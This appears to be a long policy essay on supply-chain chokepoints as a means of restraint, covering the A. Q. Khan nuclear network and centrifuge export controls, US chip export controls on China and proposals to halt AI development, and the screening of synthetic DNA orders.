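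Pakistan began investigating Khan in 2000. Its intelligence service raided an aircraft he had chartered to North Korea but found nothing, and President Pervez Musharraf forced him to retire from his laboratory in 2001. The Arms Control Association concludes that his clients, rather than his government, brought about his downfall. Iran revealed in October 2003 that it had foreign suppliers, when it was under pressure to prove to the IAEA that it had not enriched uranium to weapons grade.

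In the same month, Western governments seized the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* attributes the seizure to the CIA's infiltration of a Malaysian company that was making the parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme before the end of the year. Khan confessed in early February 2004 (RFE/RL, 2004), and the Pakistani government put him under house arrest.

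Khan's arrest didn't end the trade. In 2007, Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* reported the IISS's finding that parts of his network were still active and that Iran had built its own purchasing network, at least as large as Khan's.

### Kemp's case against supply controls

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department on non-proliferation, thinks governments rely too heavily on withholding technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of a type developed in the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block.

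His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the research covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing improved almost everywhere while the requirements for making a simple centrifuge stayed the same.

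Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources that many or most developing countries could now assemble. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, cites the article for a slightly different count: 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help, and several others could have managed without it.

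These cases are strong evidence that a state can succeed without imports, but weaker evidence about how many states would. Kemp studied only countries that had centrifuge programmes, so the cases exclude any government that never began one, perhaps because it expected to be unable to buy the parts.

The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early American study, by the company Union Carbide, of how long countries would need to be able to produce weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges. The study estimated about 5 years for highly industrial countries such as Germany or Sweden, 6.5 for intermediate ones such as Israel or Brazil, and 8 for non-industrial ones such as Cuba or Egypt. The non-industrial countries would also need help from a highly industrial one, so a refusal to help could have stopped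 them altogether. Kemp argues that hardly any country is still in that position.

The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group knew its reach was limited. George Vest, an American official who helped set it up, wrote that the 1975 guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing nuclear weapons on its own.

### What controls can still do

Kemp doesn't want to abolish the controls, and he accepts that they hold back the spread of higher-performance centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb. Jenkins adds that a state cut off from suppliers has to develop the technology itself and spend time fixing the resulting faults. The state can instead turn to the black market, but RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* recounts that Khan charged high prices and sometimes supplied goods so poor he had to replace them. A programme that takes years longer gives other governments more time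 to bargain with the state, threaten it or remove its reasons for wanting a weapon.

Controls can also expose a programme, because a state that has to look abroad for parts may reveal what it is building. Britain discovered Pakistan's centrifuges through an attempted purchase in 1976, and the *BBC China*'s cargo showed what Libya was buying. However, the equipment Pakistan sought was not under control, so the attempted purchase exposed its programme, rather than any export control. Licensing makes such discoveries more likely, since companies have to report orders that they might otherwise fill without comment, and governments can compare the applications they refuse.

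Even so, Iraq bought heavily abroad in the 1980s, and neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence services understood the scale of its project until 1991. A state that makes everything at home places no foreign orders for others to notice, and Kemp considers a secret centrifuge plant enormously difficult to detect by other means. The case for export controls as an aid to detection is therefore weakest for the states he worries about, which are capable enough not to need foreign suppliers.

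### Libya and the management of scientists

In 1997 Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant from Khan, and it also received blueprints for a nuclear explosive device. It made almost no progress with either. When inspectors came to remove the equipment after 2003, they found much of it still in its packing crates.

Defective goods and the seizure of the *BBC China* may have contributed to Libya's failure. But Libya left crates unopened, which suggests that it could not have used better equipment either, because it could buy machines but not an organisation that knew how to install and run them.

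The political scientist Jacques Hymans believes this explains far more than Libya. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) he compared the seventeen weapons projects that scholars broadly agree had a firm commitment from a country's top leaders. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, and those three took about seventeen years. If technical difficulty had been decisive, the later projects should have been faster, since much of the science was public and sensitive equipment was on sale.

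Hymans rejects export controls as an explanation for the slowdown because they were weak until the early 1990s, by which time it had already begun. A lack of money doesn't explain it either. Iraq spent about a billion dollars without producing any highly enriched uranium, and the countries that failed were richer per head, on average, than those that succeeded.

His own explanation is how the projects were managed. Scientists did well where leaders left technical decisions to them, as in the American, Soviet, British and French projects. Most later projects were in states where a ruler could override experts and political loyalty counted for more than competence. He argues that China succeeded because General Nie Rongzhen protected its scientists from Mao's politics and finished the bomb in 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution sent many leading experts to farms.

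Seventeen cases is a small sample, and the later projects differed from the earlier ones in other respects, including the need for secrecy. Specialists also disagree about what went wrong inside the projects. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, also finds weak institutions in Iraq and weaker ones in Libya, where Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state. But in her account, too little supervision was as much a problem as too much. She says that the scientists mostly worked without interference, and that the two rulers knew no nuclear science, heard only what their scientists chose to report and had no clear picture of how the work was going.

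Kemp accepts part of this. He says running a research programme is still hard, Libya and possibly Iraq were limited by their own institutions, and technology controls can make such limitations worse. So the controls probably delay already struggling states the most and well-run programmes the least.

### Scientists who left, and scientists paid to stay

Unlike in Libya, some scientists and engineers in Yugoslavia deliberately withheld their skills from the country's nuclear weapons programme. President Tito wanted a bomb and sent young scientists to train in Western laboratories. Hymans writes that they learned there that many leading physicists loathed nuclear weapons, and that they themselves could have better careers abroad. The physicist Ivan Supek became a prominent anti-nuclear campaigner. Thousands of scientists and engineers emigrated, including several of Tito's original nuclear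 advisers, and the programme gradually declined.

Many of these people probably left for better jobs, and nobody organised their departures, but the state still lost workers it could not quickly replace. Hymans suspects that reluctance among Iran's best scientists slowed its programme too, though he calls the evidence circumstantial. He warned in 2013 that bombing Iran might end that reluctance by rallying scientists behind the government.

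When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists for civilian research. The US Department of Energy ran similar programmes. These efforts tried to prevent sales of knowledge by giving the scientists another income rather than by forbidding the sales.

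It is hard to tell how much these programmes achieved. Hymans observes that the scientists who left the former Soviet Union went overwhelmingly to North America and Western Europe. This could be because the programmes worked, or because few of the scientists ever wanted to work for a country like Libya. A would-be nuclear state may also struggle to tell an expert from a fraud. Argentina's president Juan Perón backed an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, who announced in the early 1950s that he had achieved controlled fusion. Richter had misread his experiment, and Perón lost the support of Argentina's physicists.

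### Supply controls up to 2026

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew from seven members to 48 participating governments by its fiftieth anniversary (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The group says, in an account published by the IAEA in May 2026, that few NPT members have ever been refused a listed item and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Developing countries have nonetheless criticised the controls, in a long dispute over how to balance preventing the spread of weapons with sharing peaceful technology (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*). In the 1970s, French diplomats had feared that outsiders would regard the group as a cartel.

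Members have also made exceptions. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* records that Russia and China continued to honour older contracts with India and Pakistan, and that Russia sold India nuclear fuel on grounds of safety. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its facilities, even though the group had been formed in response to India's nuclear test. The United States had by then agreed to pursue civilian nuclear cooperation with India. The refusal that governments imposed on suppliers lasted in this case only as long as those governments wanted it, and the strongest of them, the United States, had come to value India as a partner.

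Iran shows the limits of refusing to supply parts most clearly. It bought from Khan, built its own purchasing network, and then made centrifuges and enriched uranium in large plants at home. By then other governments could no longer stop the work by withholding parts, so they turned to sanctions, negotiation and sabotage, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the plants.

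## Advanced AI chips: a supply chain with few suppliers

Khan could buy centrifuges in pieces because hundreds of companies made the pieces. Controls on the most advanced chips are harder to evade because a single Dutch company sells the machines that print them. Since 2019 the United States has used this scarcity of suppliers to make them refuse sales to China. Some campaigners want to use the same suppliers to stop dangerous AI everywhere, including in the United States.

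### From mirrors to data centres

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. A fab can print very small features with DUV by exposing each layer several times, but the extra steps cost money and ruin more chips.

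ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Each is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect that even a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to replicate the supply chain for advanced chips.

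Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machines steer it with mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, which wants an international ban on building superintelligent AI, says that probably no other company could make these mirrors. ASML agreed in 2016 to buy about a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business, and the two companies work so closely that neither would be likely to refuse a customer unless the other did too.

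TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips, according to a PauseAI figure from about 2025. Samsung and Intel are the nearest alternatives. A new chip factory costs $10 billion to $20 billion. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Three companies make the most advanced kinds in quantity, and all three also use ASML's machines, so a customer that switches memory suppliers still depends on ASML.

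Buyers have more choice further down the chain. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on sale, but Google and Amazon design their own and AMD sells rival chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received a little over 60% of spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and many smaller companies also rent out AI chips.

| Stage | Largest supplier | Share, about 2025 | Real alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
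| EUV optics | Zeiss | All | None |
| EUV machines | ASML | All | None |
| Fabrication of AI chips | TSMC | About 90% | Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | Over half | Samsung, Micron |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | Well over half | Google, Amazon, AMD |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon | About 30% | Microsoft, Google and many smaller companies |

Either ASML or Zeiss could therefore stop the production of new EUV machines on its own. Neither could immediately stop chip production, because fabs already own hundreds of machines. But those machines need servicing and spare parts. According to PauseAI, they also have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan.

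### How Washington made foreign suppliers refuse

ASML and TSMC are not American, but the United States can restrict sales by such companies through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced fab contains American tools, so the rule can cover a chip that never enters the United States. In 2020 the US government used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. This was an example of what Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

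The US government used diplomacy to restrict sales of EUV machines to China. The Dutch government had licensed a sale, but let the licence lapse in 2019 after American lobbying. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

The October 2022 controls were much broader. They required licences to sell China chips above set performance levels or tools for making advanced chips. They also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs make such chips, so the government was withholding skilled labour as well as goods. American toolmakers complained that foreign competitors would take their orders, the same problem that had led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to need France. In 2023 Japan introduced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began to require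 licences for its more advanced DUV machines.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits. When the United States tightened the limits in October 2023, the company designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

The allies still disagree about how far the controls should go. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". ASML has a lot at stake because it earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

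### Reversals over the H20 and H200

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was telling companies not to buy the chip.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Under the January 2026 rule, sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and chips that passed through the country on the way to China faced a 25% tariff (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved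 H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), although the Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

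Approval did not guarantee delivery, because Beijing restricted imports to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them.

The United States also changed its position on rented chips. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether this covered Chinese customers who rented computing power from abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began buying unusually large numbers of chips. Commerce Department guidance seemed to permit such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government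 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the department's statement that providing computing capacity as a service "would not be subject" to the export regulations.

In November 2026 the department issued a rule against the practice. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data centre already owns, if it later begins to rent them to Chinese customers. The department maintains that its older rule had prohibited such rentals since 2023, contrary to what companies relying on its guidance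 had understood.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of division within the administration. The rule came days after Huang resigned amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Only a year separated the decision to sell H200s from the rule on rentals, so a refusal the government compels can change almost as quickly as a voluntary one.

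### Chinese chips and chipmaking machines

Without EUV, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has made advanced chips by exposing wafers repeatedly with DUV machines. PauseAI cites a 2024 report that SMIC could produce 5-nanometre chips this way, but adds that it loses many chips to defects. (Smaller nanometre labels indicate newer generations of chips.) In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If he was right, the approvals of early 2026 covered more than four times Huawei's 2025 output.

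China has started to replace the older foreign machines. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, that China had begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, which use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the pattern. The target is five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A Chinese EUV prototype exists but has not made any chips.

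According to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date. That autumn the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a light source for such a machine but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, similar to the earliest Western sources, and expects to need three to five more years to bring the technology to market. Nobody outside the company has verified the output, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

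Huawei is also trying to do without EUV. It plans to shorten the connections within chips and pack their circuits more tightly, which it says could give it the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The forecast is Huawei's own, but it describes a kind of substitution that estimates of replacement time tend to miss.

Stockpiles have weakened the controls on DUV machines. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have bought enough machines from ASML to expand for three years. A ban on servicing would affect them sooner than a ban on new sales, because Chinese fabs would start to lose output within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%.

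Dassen also argues that limits on sales will push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. This argument serves ASML's interests, but it is plausible, because a Chinese fab that can buy ASML's machines has little reason to test unproven local ones. Still, China created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, years before the controls, and Chinese chipmaking tools would probably have improved anyway. The controls gave local toolmakers guaranteed customers but also deprived them of some foreign parts and expertise, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

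### Smuggled chips and the gap between models

Smuggling makes it harder to measure what the controls achieve, because its scale is so uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Restricted companies can also evade the controls by having another company place the order. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found that TSMC had made its main component, apparently for a different Chinese company that had placed the order. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips involved may have reached China.

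The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in the performance of its AI models. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their data and China about 15%. A reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, compares models using an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October 2026, scored 162, which an American model had exceeded six months earlier. The gap was smaller still when users voted on anonymous answers. Stanford's AI Index reported that the best American model's lead on this measure fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But users can prefer an answer for its style, and easy questions don't separate strong models well.

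The length of the lag is a poor measure of the controls' effect. American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, and would probably have more computing power without any controls. Chinese developers have also relied on chips bought before the rules tightened, weaker chips made for China, smuggled chips and rented ones, so their models are weak evidence of what a complete cut-off would do. Developers can also narrow a gap in models without more chips, by copying published methods or training on the answers of a rival's model.

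The best evidence that the controls hurt the Chinese companies they target is a 2024 statement by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek nonetheless released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones, trained on about 2,000 of the chips Nvidia had weakened for China.

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Any shortage in 2026 was therefore partly caused by Chinese industrial policy. The refusals also suggest that Beijing values independence from American suppliers more than the computing power it gave up.

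### China's refusal to supply rare earths

A country that withholds an input from another country may depend on that country for a different input. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, cars, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within two months some carmakers had halted production lines because they lacked magnets.

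In late May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in early July as part of an agreement that restored rare-earth supplies. At the end of September it extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. China responded in October with much wider rare-earth controls. One of these resembled the foreign direct product rule and applied to foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. On 30 October Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce that suspended each side's latest rules for a year.

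China's refusal clearly contributed to these American retreats, since the two governments negotiated them together. Its influence on the H200 decision that December is less certain, because Nvidia had also been lobbying for sales. Washington issued the rule on rented chips in November 2026 despite the truce. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that Trump has suggested China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

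The rare-earth dispute shows that a builder with a chokepoint of its own can retaliate, and the outcome then depends on which side runs short first. The simple model of refusal leaves this out because it assumes that the builder can only wait or find a substitute.

### Proposals to halt AI everywhere

Everything the United States did to China's chip supply left American developers free to buy as many chips as they could afford. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to use the supply chain against all developers, because they believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone whoever built it. In their supplement at If Anyone Builds It, which they present as a first draft rather than an authoritative plan, they divide AI progress into three causes and propose a restriction on each:

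1. **More and better chips.** Governments would shut down production of specialised AI chips and monitor the few key suppliers. Fabs could keep making chips for phones, with checks that they made nothing else.
2. **Longer and larger training runs.** Governments would locate the existing chips and inspect the large data centres that hold them, so that owners could run existing, less capable systems but not develop new ones.
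3. **Better algorithms.** Governments would make certain AI research illegal to conduct or publish. Yudkowsky and Soares think the people with the necessary skills probably number in the hundreds or low thousands.

Much of the plan depends on data centres being hard to hide. A country could put one inside a mountain and generate its electricity there, but an observer would notice the fuel deliveries. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that powering 10,000 advanced chips would take about one tank truck of diesel a day, and powering 200,000 would take about 20.

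PauseAI wants governments to prepare the means for a pause even if they don't yet want one. Its proposals include a register of AI chips' locations, and firmware (the permanent software in a device) that would stop a chip after a certain amount of use unless its owner had a licence. A single authority would issue the licences. PauseAI doesn't expect any country to do this alone, because that country would bear the economic cost while everyone shared the added safety, so it campaigns for an international agreement.

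A more drastic proposal, circulated on LessWrong, is to get rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back chips from anyone who had kept some, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also have to watch former employees in case they rebuilt the industry in secret. Supporters say consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much in the last decade. They expect the United States to be the main obstacle, because it leads in both chips and AI.

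These plans don't rely on any company deciding to refuse. Having only a few suppliers makes the rules easier to enforce, but governments would still have to agree to impose them. Chokepoints were attractive because agreement seemed easy, and under these plans it no longer is.

### Existing chips and better algorithms

The most obvious problem is that stopping ASML or TSMC would do nothing about existing chips. Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments could probably find every relevant data centre so long as a leading system takes more than 100,000 chips to train. The approvals for Chinese-tied companies up to May 2026 would have supplied enough chips for eight clusters of that size, and the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have been enough for six. A halt to production would therefore also require inspections or a programme to collect or destroy the chips.

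Inspections get harder as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If a dangerous system took 100,000 chips today and that rate continued, it would take about 12,500 in two years and about 780 in under five. That is close to the 750-chip threshold in the new American rule on rentals. Customs officers and inspectors would then be looking for something the size of a modest commercial data centre. A builder could also fill it with old chips, so ASML's monopoly would no longer matter.

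Proponents agree that this would happen and cite it as a reason to act soon. A ban on research would slow the improvement in algorithms, and chips wear out. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that AI systems may start doing AI research themselves. This would make progress harder to control, because such systems are easy to copy and need less hardware to run than to train. Their plan assumes an early halt, and they say later plans would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

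### The danger of controlling compute

Any authority that decided who could use the world's AI chips would be extremely powerful. Critics fear that it could become permanent because whoever controlled it could use it to stay in power, especially if governments created it while democracies were weakening. They think this outcome might be worse than the risk the authority was meant to prevent.

Supporters of controls often point to uranium, which governments have monitored for decades without becoming tyrannical. Critics reply that the comparison fails because large quantities of uranium are useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations and leave everyone who uses the electricity alone. People use AI chips directly for many kinds of legitimate work, so inspectors would have to look at what users are doing to find out whether a chip is being used dangerously.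 No known method identifies only the dangerous computations while keeping all the others private.

The critics accept that some controls can be reasonable, such as export restrictions and rules requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are. Their objection grows stronger as the controls cover more chips and users.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that specialised AI chips differ from consumer hardware. Nvidia's H100 costs about $30,000 and needs the power and cooling of a data centre, so inspectors could ignore people's laptops. This is a good answer while dangerous systems need enormous clusters, but it gets weaker as the number of chips they need falls, because more ordinary businesses would come under inspection.

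Those who would dismantle the supply chain reply that nobody can abuse control over chips that don't exist, and that removing the hardware now could spare governments from having to watch everyone later, when dangerous AI has become cheap. But some authority would have to keep the factories closed and search for hidden chips, perhaps for decades. It would have less to control than a licensing body but might need the same powers of inspection. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an authority that had to prevent every violation would probably need to be more intrusive than the IAEA.

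The weight of this objection depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is without the controls. Someone who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone will accept a serious risk of tyranny to prevent it, while someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few percent may think the controls are worse than the risk they are meant to reduce.

### Whether a chip supplier has refused by its own choice

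No chip or machine maker is publicly known to have stopped selling to AI developers because it considered the technology too dangerous. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 comes closest in form, since the company stopped shipping H200 chips to China while it still had permission to sell them there. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, on how "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market. But Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. China was already rejecting most of the chips, American politicians were examining the company's dealings, and Nvidia kept selling better chips elsewhere.

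The halt also cost Nvidia little. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule on rented chips, issued the same week, could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said total revenue would not suffer because other customers were waiting for the chips. A supplier with many waiting customers loses little by refusing one, but a halt on safety grounds would require refusing all of them. That would cost Nvidia far more, and it also holds stakes in some of the developers it would be refusing.

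When chip suppliers have taken a public position on restrictions, they have usually asked for fewer. Huang lobbied to sell the H200, and ASML has criticised the MATCH Act.

In 2021 Nvidia limited some of its graphics cards to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep cards available for video-game players. The company then accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and other people later found ways around it on the rest. This is a discouraging precedent for PauseAI's licensing firmware, although a government trying to prevent a catastrophe would have much more reason than Nvidia did to make its limit secure.

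In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft was enforcing its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and was under pressure from the press and some of its employees. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

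## Synthetic DNA: manufacturers that screen orders

Most laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA buy it from a company, which makes the molecule from a sequence sent as a text file. Researchers use this DNA for vaccines, diagnostic tests and studies of single genes, but somebody could also use it to help build a dangerous virus. Many DNA companies therefore check what people order and who they are, and occasionally turn a customer down. A company that refuses a dangerous order loses one sale and keeps supplying everyone else, unlike a chip maker that cuts off all AI developers.

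### What a DNA company can see

In 2002 scientists built a virus from scratch with synthetic DNA, which showed that gene synthesis could be misused. Private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse, and some had developed software for screening orders by the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) makes the fullest case for treating DNA companies as a governance node. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they are advocates. But they and research partners assessed more than 200 other points where somebody could interfere with a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and gene-length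 DNA is hard to make at home.

An order for DNA also reveals a lot about its purpose, because the manufacturer sees the sequence as well as the customer. A company that sells pipettes can find out who is buying them but learns nothing about the experiment. DNA manufacturers therefore meet Kraakman's condition that misconduct be detectable at a reasonable cost better than most suppliers could.

Synthetic DNA does worse on the number of sources, because about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA and none of them is a chokepoint. Even if each company were 95% likely to refuse a dangerous order and they all decided independently, the chance that all 200 would refuse is about 1 in 29,000. They need a shared reason to refuse, and a few governments could provide one, because 33% of the companies are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU.

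### Checking the sequence and the customer

A company first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, employees look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Companies also check whether customers are legitimate by looking at their publications and affiliations and searching sanctions lists.

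Checking sequences is cheap, and free software can do it at thousands of DNA letters per second. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the human review would cost 7 to 20% of the order price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

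Companies also have to decide what counts as dangerous. According to IFP, governments had not published a detailed enough standard by June 2026, so companies were using different databases. A company risks losing legitimate customers if it flags too many orders and supplying something dangerous if it flags too few. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary body that includes DNA companies and makers of screening software, has sorted over 1.1 million sequences by risk and hopes regulators will adopt its classification.

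Gammack says that screening delays some orders and occasionally costs the manufacturer revenue. The manufacturer gets little in return. No one is known to have built a biological weapon with synthetic DNA, and if someone did, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to its maker without good records. Nearly all the benefit of a correct refusal goes to people who are not the manufacturer's customers.

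### The International Gene Synthesis Consortium

Public attention to the problem grew after a newspaper investigation in 2006. In 2009 five companies, Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). In the founding announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, they promised to check the complete sequence of every gene order against a shared database of regulated pathogens, and agreed on a common procedure for screening customers.

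The consortium had 23 members by 2022 (EBRC, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, 2022) and 40 members from 10 countries by 2025 (Diggans, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, 2025). Members meet monthly to exchange news and discuss worrying orders. A company must show that it can screen orders before it joins, but EBRC noted in 2022 that the consortium did not require any later test.

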